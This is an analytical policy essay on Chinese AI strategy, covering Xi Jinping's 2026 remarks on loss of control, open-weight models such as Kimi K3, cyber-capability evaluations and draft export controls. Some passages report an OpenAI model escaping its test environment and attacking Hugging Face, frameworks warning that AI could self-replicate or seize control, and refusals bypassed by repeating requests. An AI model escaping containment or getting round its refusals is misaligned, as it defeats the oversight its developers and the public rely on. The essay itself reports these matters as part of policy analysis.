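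This only partly supports Tegmark's argument that Beijing would be content with "tool AI". AI Plus, with its health assistants and smart factories, looks very much like a strategy for tool AI. But a leadership that had decided to stop at tool AI would have had no reason to add the sentence about AGI.

The adoption targets also set no upper limit on capability. Officials who have to reach 90 percent adoption of agents, however the State Council measures it, will use the agents available in 2030. If those are far more capable than today's, the policy will promote them just as strongly unless someone changes it.

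### Too much success

Job losses may give China's leaders a more immediate reason for caution than the prospect of machines taking over. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, argues that AI Plus could do more damage by succeeding than by failing. Failure would waste money and leave Beijing needing another way to stimulate the economy, but if the plan succeeds quickly, it could destroy jobs faster than even an adaptable authoritarian government can cope with.

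Singer is most worried about graduates. The *gaokao*, China's university entrance exam, helps keep society stable by giving young people from any background a chance at a good career. A student who does well at 18 and chooses a prestigious technical degree may find at 22 that AI has transformed the field. Staying on for a graduate degree, as the Party increasingly encourages, only postpones the problem to 25. These are ambitious, educated people who did what the state asked of them, and if many of them couldn't find work, it would be a political problem as well as an economic one.

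He doesn't claim this will happen. AI could create new kinds of office jobs, and China's shrinking workforce gives the government a good reason to automate. But worker shortages are likely to be worst in jobs such as caring for the old, which engineering graduates haven't trained for.

Officials have noticed the danger. A clause in the State Council's AI Plus opinion calls for using AI to assess risks to employment, and for steering innovation towards fields that create many jobs. The opinion also favours using agents first in dangerous work and jobs that are hard to fill, and it supports retraining. The Five-Year Plan includes a line on strengthening AI's capacity to create jobs. Experts working with TC260, the standards committee behind the chatbot tests, have listed falling demand for labour among AI's risks. The government is also revising which subjects universities offer. Singer mentions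 a rumour that the NDRC is commissioning a large study of the labour market.

All this is modest compared with the targets it accompanies. The opinion sets dates and percentages for adoption but none for employment, so officials can miss a target by automating too slowly but not by putting graduates out of work. Beijing could change that, and it can interrupt AI services when it wants to. In 2025 it had technology companies switch off AI functions across the country during the four days of the *gaokao* to prevent cheating. Keeping AI out of offices for years would be much harder, because employers would by then depend on it and the officials enforcing the ban would have spent years promoting it.

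## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on openness and loss of control

The Five-Year Plan and the AI Plus policy show what Beijing wants from AI but very little about what its leaders fear. Xi said more about those fears on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his most detailed public statement on AI so far. He had never attended the conference before, though Shanghai has held it since 2018. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) quotes the letter Xi sent to the first conference, in which he called AI an opportunity that would also bring "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance.

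Much of the 2026 speech was an offer to developing countries. The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Asia Society notes that no major Western democracy signed. Foreign reporters mostly interpreted the speech as a challenge to the United States. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, led with Xi's demand that no single country dominate the industry. But Xi also told this audience that governments must guard against losing control of AI, which he had no obvious need to mention if he only wanted to promote Chinese technology.

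### The four views

Xi built the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), around four views on how countries should develop and govern AI. In the first, on openness, he urges countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (鼓励开源开放、合作共享, in the official bilingual text). Of these terms, only "open source" refers to publishing models. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials also use "openness" for trade and investment.

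Sheehan reads the line as restating existing policy, since Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had a very similar one. He had expected something stronger if the leadership was fully committed to open models, because they are China's best selling point in the countries Xi was addressing. Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, is more confident that the policy will last. She thinks Beijing sees a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI while the United States has no cheap, open alternative. Kristy Loke, in the Asia Society report, considers openness central to all four views, but she means a broad willingness to share know-how and infrastructure, which could continue even if companies stopped publishing weights. Sheehan's reading fits the wording best, because Xi endorsed open source without promising anything about future models.

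The second view is that AI must be "secure and controllable" (安全可控). Xi said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". American safety researchers would agree with this passage more readily than with the rest of the speech, but in the next sentence Xi criticised countries that stretch the concept of national security and put their own security above that of others. Sheehan calls this a "not too subtle dig" at the United States.

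The third view is about culture. Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. In context, he was talking about protecting national cultures, though his words resemble descriptions of alignment, the researchers' term for getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Protecting national culture is a real concern in small countries whose people mostly use foreign AI. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would apply the principle to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data in traditional Chinese characters to depend less on mainland models.

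The fourth view is that the United Nations should have an important role in governing AI and that countries should agree on a global framework soon. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six international groupings and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan suspects Beijing will deliver less than it did on similar earlier programmes, because the government is short of money.

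Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change. He then said that, with AI advancing at "staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). In the Chinese, which is slightly more pointed than the official English, the need for these measures grows with the speed of the technology. Sheehan reads the saying as a hint that Xi had described the current plan and might change it if circumstances changed.

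Xi did not suggest slowing AI down. Earlier in the speech, he compared Chinese AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), keeps the line about human control but omits the one about loss of control. The omission may not be significant, since the summary also leaves out the old saying and the horse comparison.

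### How the warnings built up

Most of what Xi said about risk in Shanghai was familiar. In April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for the same monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also used "controllable" in two senses. He wanted "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning ones that China could make without foreign help, and later asked officials to ensure the "controllability" of AI itself. Opening that year's World AI Conference three months afterwards, Premier Li Qiang said that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security (Taipei Times, 2025).

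Chinese experts had been more explicit than either man. In September 2025 they published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. The framework isn't binding, but it helps officials decide which risks need technical standards. Its first version, from 2024, had already suggested that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version made preventing loss of control one of its principles, in the same phrase (防范失控) that Xi used ten months later.

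Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" probably comes from the same document, and Sheehan quotes the passage that explains it. The inherent risks are technical, such as flaws in models and algorithms or poor training data. Other risks arise when people build AI into networks and services. In this passage, at least, secondary harm in the real world and in people's thinking, and "even catastrophic risks", result from people misusing the technology.

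Xi first mentioned technology getting out of control (技术失控) at a closed Politburo session on 30 January 2026. The official summary, in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026), mentions only that he asked officials to guard against "related risks". Outsiders didn't learn of the remark until the Party's theory journal, Qiushi (2026), printed the speech on 1 June. That version, Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), lists technology out of control as a new kind of risk, next to ethical failures and the abuse of data. He was discussing future industries in general, which also include quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Editors may have revised the text before printing it, so the exact words could date from the spring.

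In April 2026, between the session and its publication, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) removed "loss of control" from its rules on AI companions. Officials usually add a leader's favourite phrases to their documents, so they probably did not yet consider this one obligatory.

On 8 July, nine days before the Shanghai speech, Xi addressed scientists in Beijing at a joint meeting of the national science awards, the two national academies and the main scientific association. His overall message was encouraging, as reflected in the headline of Xinhua's report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). In the text published by Hubei Daily (2026), he listed AI first among the fields with major original achievements. But he also warned that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by the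 consultancy Trivium China, describes this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

The cliché is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the danger that is becoming more apparent could as easily be fraud, job losses or cyber attacks as an AI that disobeys. The stronger evidence is that Xi raised the subject repeatedly in six months, to different audiences. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, observes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a list of other topics. In July Xi gave it more attention in both speeches.

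### What Xi may have meant by control

Arcesati believes the Shanghai speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She thinks he most likely meant AI systems going wrong, and perhaps behaving unpredictably. But she is unsure whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. She takes Xi's reference to inherent risks as one sign that they might, since these could include flaws in a model's design. Loke thinks this part of the speech overlaps with Western concerns about misaligned AI, although the language differs.

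The framework's definition weakens that clue. If inherent risks include faulty algorithms and poor data, they cover errors that involve no loss of control, such as a chatbot inventing court cases. They could also cover a system that deceives its developers, but Xi did not single that out.

According to Sheehan's notes, "loss of control" is ambiguous in Chinese policy, while "always under human control" is the standard expression for humanity keeping control of AI as a whole. Xi used both. He had already endorsed "always under human control" in 2023, so repeating it doesn't show that he has become more worried. The newer phrase, "loss of control", may show that, but its meaning is uncertain. Sheehan also calls his notes a first draft and says he may be reading too much into the ending.

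Concern for China's reputation may explain some of the change. Lu argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China's leaders gain more by showing that they share foreigners' concerns. In 2025, for example, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for binding limits on AI, and people like them could affect how other countries receive Chinese technology. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

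Concern for reputation explains the Shanghai speech well, since Xi gave it to foreign leaders while launching an international organisation. It explains the January session less well, because his remarks there were meant only for the Politburo, at least until the text appeared in June. Nor does it explain why Xi warned Chinese scientists on 8 July. He probably does think that AI is becoming more dangerous, whatever danger he has in mind.

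In the *Qiushi* essay from the same week, Wen Ping, a pen name for official commentary, took a broad view of human control and argued that technology should forever remain a tool of humans. This suggests another reading of Xi's phrase "trusted tool", which fits a worry about people depending too much on AI and a fear of rebellious machines equally well.

### What regulators and laboratories were doing

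People who spoke to Chinese regulators and developers at the conference found little sign of alarm. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the part of the Asia Society report on regulators' focus on content, adds that the regulators paid comparatively little attention to whether AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, though he says some safety institutes are taking more interest in it.

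The laboratories already considered the existing rules a burden. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe, because companies short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly. These people want the chips, so they have an interest in saying this. Graylin also found that the laboratories think of AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work", rather than something godlike. People who expect that kind of AGI have less reason to ask whether it might take over.

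Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away with a different impression. In his part of the Asia Society report, he calls Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo describes a growing network of Chinese organisations that test advanced models. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a method for checking how AI agents behave and use tools throughout their development. In Beijing, a group under Zeng Yi studies autonomous agents and risks to human survival.

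Graylin and Triolo mostly describe different groups: Graylin's conclusion is about regulators and companies, while Triolo's best examples come from research institutes, which so far have little power over the companies. Triolo finds little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. If the leadership considered loss of control an urgent danger, an obvious early step would be to give someone the authority to test models before release and influence their approval.

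The binding requirements are no further along. The November 2025 chatbot standard does not cover loss of control, even though the framework published two months earlier had made preventing it a principle. At the conference, officials and academics discussed more practical forms of control. Samm Sacks, who contributed to the DigiChina forum, heard them debate whether AI agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture until they are taken out of service. The identity numbers would extend the state's system for identifying internet users to machines. They would help the police find the owner of a robot that hurt someone, but would do little to restrain a system that could outwit its supervisors.

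Xi's speech may still change how China regulates AI. Schaefer expects tighter regulation, with more testing of what models can do before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), published a week after the speech, she argued that Beijing ranks stability ahead of near-term gains and would rather develop AI over a decade than rush to build the most advanced model. If new tests checked whether models deceive their operators or resist being shut down, they would be much better evidence of what officials fear than anything in the speech. More tests for political content would not help show whether officials fear losing control of AI.

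### Does Xi think a superintelligence could escape him?

Tegmark's argument that Beijing would refuse to build a superintelligence depends on China's leaders believing that nobody could control one. Xi has made the weaker claim that AI could get out of control and that governments should take measures to prevent this. He asks officials to keep improving those measures, so he presumably expects them to work. In terms of the earlier calculation, he treats the chance of keeping control as something his government can raise.

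He also didn't mention superintelligence or AGI, although Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had prepared a report for one of the conference's own forums with "the age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代) in its title. Xi may consider the idea too speculative for a head of state, or he may not have formed a view. He opened by asking how people should get along with machines that think, which suggests that he expects AI to become much more capable. But he never suggested that China should refuse to build such machines.

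Xi may fear more than he says. If he believed that a machine could remove the Party from power, he would have good reasons not to tell foreign presidents. In January he was speaking to the Politburo, where he had less need to reassure anyone. Even there, if the printed version is accurate, he put technology out of control in the same short list as data abuse, then went on to discuss international cooperation and the training of officials. This suggests that he sees it as a risk for officials to manage, and he gave no sign that he considers it a threat to the regime.

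Xi could have become more worried after the speech. Triolo notes that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and that this became public around the time of the conference. Nothing in Xi's speech suggests he was responding to it. The incident would have been a vivid example for a government that had just started to talk about losing control of AI, but Chinese leaders could also have concluded that American companies were careless and that their own would do better.

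The speech is evidence against the claim that China's leaders have never considered the danger. But it provides little support for the belief Tegmark attributes to them, and the passage on open source is evidence against that belief. Xi encouraged open source and called for permanent human control in the same speech, so he evidently didn't think the models Chinese companies were then giving away were close to escaping human control.

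## Open-weight models from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai, the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, on a well-known ranking for web programming. No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The government didn't stop it, and the Beijing Municipal Government even advertised the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

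### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Chinese officials supported open-source software long before they began regulating chatbots. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, the 2021 Five-Year Plan encouraged institutions to publish their code because officials thought this sped up technical progress. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but wasn't the only cause.

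The companies also had commercial reasons to publish weights, which became much stronger after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, had kept its main model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, later said that R1 changed management's mind because it showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from hosted access. He also said that Americans wouldn't trust a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter the American market. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites his account as evidence that companies would publish weights without a push from Beijing.

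More releases followed every few months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, which Webster attributes to its large cloud business, and kept Qwen 3.7 closed too. It returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8, which it announced two days after Xi's speech, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*. Chinese media had reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers wanted the revenue from hosting. A Chinese company may therefore close a model for commercial reasons, without instructions from the government.

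Open weights can also come with conditions. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3 has a restrictive licence, and Moonshot wants a share of the revenue when other companies host its model. Such a licence matters to a cloud company that could be sued, but it won't stop a criminal from using the model.

### How far behind the American models

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of general ability, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese companies make most, but not all, of the leading open-weight models. CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4, of about eight months.

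The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, and included some that outsiders can't study in advance. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on a discussion site, finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applies to Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four.

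*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber attacks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, but was nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so Chinese companies seem to have been catching up. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether they will match the large jumps American models made in April 2026.

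Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, a model had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the other, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so this result is less alarming than the same result against a defended network would be.

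American officials accuse Moonshot of getting this close by copying. According to Lawfare, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had carried out large-scale distillation of American models, training its own model on their answers. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts doubt that K3 came from Fable. If Kratsios is right, the short lag depends partly on American companies continuing to release better models that Moonshot can copy.

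Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, in November 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a programming test, just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall in an independent comparison of how well models complete real users' tasks, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

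### What Beijing gains

The most practical benefit of publishing a model's weights is that other people supply the computers to run it. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Chinese companies struggle to serve millions of users and train the next model with the same chips. If they publish the weights, foreign companies can run the model on their own hardware, and developers around the world can improve it.

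Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have, which helps them compete with Nvidia. The United States has no legal means of controlling published weights, so American restrictions on chips don't stop Chinese models from spreading.

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly. In *China’s AI is spreading fast. Here’s how to stop the security risks*, Fedasiuk puts Chinese models at 1 percent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 and 30 percent a year later. Even governments that compete with China have paid for work built on them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's government AI programme gave money to Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it launched in March 2026. The model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.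 Singapore's national model is built on Qwen. Success abroad also helps Chinese start-ups at home. Webster thinks the attention DeepSeek received showed them that an open release could attract investors and talented staff.

China now has an institution for promoting this technology, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July with the UN secretary-general present. Its declared purpose is to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up a decade earlier to offer poorer countries development money. Beijing is now mainly offering models, which members could already download for free, but the organisation can add training, help with running the models and political backing. That help may matter because K3 costs more to use than earlier Chinese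 models, which is a burden for poor countries, as Irene Zhang points out in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*.

Some Chinese scholars expect influence in return. The law professor Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept" Chinese technical standards. He may be too optimistic, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep it and ignore the standards. Beijing has more leverage over countries that want the next model or rely on Chinese companies for hosting and repairs.

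Cheung and Wang also argue that open weights serve national security, because ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline on secret data and no foreign supplier can cut them off. This is a good reason for the state to want copies of Chinese weights, but it doesn't explain why everyone else may have them, since Moonshot could give the army a copy without publishing anything.

### Why dissidents are an unlikely trigger

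Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will end open releases once dissidents can use them to organise against the Party. He argues that a dissident would still need hardware that can cost millions of dollars and would face political restrictions in the weights, identity checks and monitored platforms. He adds that discontent too widespread for the police to contain would endanger the Party with or without AI.

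Officials were evidently paying attention to open weights before K3 came out. By 7 July the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. K3 is therefore less likely to have escaped officials' notice. A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another explanation, which is that hardly anyone except the United States has the computers to use such a model against China, and the United States has better models anyway.

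### From a server room to a laptop

Both arguments depend partly on hardware being expensive, which we can check with arithmetic. To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in a computer's memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with two trillion parameters needs 4,000 gigabytes (GB). Users can compress each parameter to 4 bits, which reduces this to 1,000 GB but usually lowers quality somewhat.

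An Nvidia H200, a chip made for data centres, has 141 GB. Eight of them can just hold the compressed model, and 32 can hold the full one. The prices below are rough assumptions, with each H200 at $35,000:

| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could run it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters | 4,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 8 to 32 data-centre chips | $280,000 to $1.1 million, chips alone |
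| 35 billion parameters | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | Laptop with 32 GB, using 4 bits | $2,000 |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB | Laptop with 16 GB, using 4 bits | $1,000 |

So Webster's estimate of millions of dollars is about right for running the largest models at full quality, including servers, networking and cooling. A server with eight such chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household circuit can supply.

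A patient user could spend much less. The largest Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters for each word they produce. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. A two-trillion-parameter model with the same proportion would use about 74 billion, or 37 GB when compressed. A server that keeps the model in ordinary memory and reads 400 GB a second could write at most 11 tokens, or fragments of words, each second. The server might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and it would be fast enough for a conversation but very slow for a cyber attack. AISI allowed its models 100 million tokens for each simulated attack. This server would need more than three months to write that many, although it could read text faster than it writes.

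Renting is cheaper still. AISI estimates that one of those attacks would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The cost of buying hardware therefore hinders the dissident mostly by pushing her to rent, which in China would mean giving the cloud company her identity. To use a foreign company, she would need a way past the state's internet blocks and probably a foreign means of payment.

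A small model that runs on a laptop is not subject to that check after the download. DeepSeek published an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which needs about 4 GB when compressed. It is much weaker than R1, but small models have improved quickly. In Epoch's index, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from February 2026 scores 144.9 and the R1 version from May 2025 scores 142.2, which is roughly equal because the margins of error overlap. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the memory needed for about the same score fell by a factor of 19 in nine months. Epoch tested the hosted version of the Qwen model, which may differ from the downloadable one.

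If the same reduction in size were possible for Kimi K3, a model of similar ability in spring 2027 would have about 150 billion parameters and fit on an expensive laptop. This is a guess from a single comparison, and small models often do better on tests than in practical use because they store fewer facts.

As capable models shrink, the cost of hardware is the barrier that weakens most. Political training also weakens somewhat. Distilled models can inherit the censorship of the model they learned from, but retraining a small model to remove it takes far less computing power than retraining a huge one. Our dissident could use her laptop to write a pamphlet or learn how to avoid surveillance, and no company would have a log of it. But identity checks and monitored platforms remain just as strong against anyone who wants a large audience, so she would still have to get past them to distribute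 the pamphlet widely.

Webster's conclusion therefore mostly holds, although it now depends on two barriers. It is weakest for small groups of people who already know each other and don't need a platform. Such groups existed long before AI, and the police can find them in other ways, such as through informers and phone records.

### What might change officials' minds

Cyber attacks are the more likely reason for a clampdown, because an attacker can do harm without reaching an audience. Webster uses Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a benchmark. It found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for years, and Anthropic at first gave it only to organisations it trusted. If a Chinese company published a model this capable, criminals and hostile governments could use it against Chinese networks. China might also be blamed for a disaster elsewhere, as it was for Covid.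 The researcher Mark Witzke said in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that China might then make the same calculation as the United States and decide that such models are too dangerous to release.

Webster thinks officials will act only when risks they can't reduce outweigh the benefits, which may happen later than foreigners expect. China's networks were already vulnerable to American spies, so a better open model changes their security less than it might seem. Mythos also needed Anthropic's security experts and computers to find those flaws. Webster asks whether any attackers have the skill, money and motive to hurt China and lack only a better open model.

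K3's one complete attack suggests that this second reason is getting weaker. Once the testers gave it access to the network, the model planned and carried out the steps itself, which reduces the skill its user needs. Lawfare predicts that criminals will use open models for hacks that embarrass the Party, and that the Party will respond with regulation.

Moonshot has started to limit what it publishes. It removed data about cyber attacks from K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the change. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than K3. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, that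 would allow it to publish a model with any hacking ability that closed American models already have, including Mythos. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights were out. A few weeks earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that write malware or find software vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express.

A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could also alarm the leadership, even if this happened only in a safe laboratory demonstration. Webster points out that Beijing would have choices short of a ban. It could make companies remove dangerous material from the training data or train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is unreliable in open-weight models. AISI found that when DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, repeating the request a few times was enough to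 make it comply.

Chinese experts also told Webster that American companies will probably run into any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block its own releases. The lag is only four to eight months, and in that time the American developer would have to notice the danger and make it public, and Chinese officials would have to recognise it in a model that a Chinese company was about to release. No Chinese body clearly has the authority to check models for such dangers before release. If the weights were already public, officials could only prepare for the consequences.

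### A tolerance that depends on being behind

Beijing's acceptance of K3 is good evidence that officials don't see political misuse of today's open models as a serious danger. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because most of the reasons for tolerating K3 apply to a country that is behind. Publishing K3 gave the United States nothing it didn't already have, and Chinese companies gave their models away partly because they had too few chips and weren't trusted enough abroad to sell them. A Chinese company with the world's best model could charge for it, and the state would have a military reason to keep it from the Americans.

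The limits on users would matter less too. Today an attacker still needs skill to get the most out of an open model, and a dissident needs other people. A superintelligence could supply the skill and might find new ways around identity checks and censors. The cost of running it might protect the state for a while, but the Qwen comparison suggests that this protection could fade within a few years.

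Webster suspects that people who keep asking when Beijing will clamp down misunderstand how its leaders see threats. He may be right about the models released so far. But that is weak evidence against Tegmark's view that the leaders would reject superintelligence, since even leaders who feared it could have considered K3 harmless. Beijing has not yet had to decide whether a company may publish the most capable model in the world.

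## The October 2026 draft export controls on AI models

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Chinese officials were already discussing whether foreigners should have the country's best models. In the month before 8 July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which NDRC officials also attended. Reuters learned of the talks from three unnamed people, and The Straits Times published its report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials raised possible limits on open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. One of the three people said officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

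Two of the people said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, because it could find flaws in Chinese software and Washington might use it against China. Keeping Chinese models in China wouldn't prevent that, but Mythos may have shown officials how valuable such a model could be. Officials also had a recent American example to follow. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, and the company had to switch both off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

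At a round table in May, some Chinese legal experts proposed going further than the ministry eventually did. Under their proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could not be published at all, or could be published only for use inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary.

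### What the ministries proposed

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of controlled exports. They would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. AI accounts for 23 of the additions, and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items. The main ones, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them, are:

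| Field | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models above a size or ranking threshold; models trained on "important data" |
| Cyber attacks | AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical systems | AI that helps find software flaws |
| Agents | High-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Advanced planning, tool use and cooperation between agents |
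| Deepfakes | Some systems for checking whether material is authentic | Detectors that are at least 98% accurate |
| Computing | None | Design of some AI and memory chips; technology for clusters of over 10,000 AI chips |
| Language | None | Advanced voice identification and translation of Chinese and minority languages |

The data rules can apply to a model of any size. The state protects core data most strictly. Important data is a broader class of information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A company doesn't need a licence for using important data if it makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the model's training data and the company meets several other conditions, such as ensuring that the model doesn't reproduce the important data.

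Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that the ministries had been working on the draft since the first half of the year. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told the account that the technical limits kept changing to match the industry and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The July meetings were therefore probably part of the drafting process, not a sudden reaction to Mythos or K3.

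The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, even if the export had already begun. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license.

Public consultation closed on 15 November, but no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), which the Korean law firm Yulchon posted on 1 December, says the final scope is still to be determined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which another firm posted on 3 December, also calls the changes a proposal, though its text may predate the consultation deadline.

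### The thresholds for large models

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- training it took at least 10^26 FLOP, meaning individual arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten when the company exports it.

The core technology includes the model's weights, source code, and design, important copies saved during training, and methods for training the model or running it faster. Companies that publish weights usually keep much of the rest secret.

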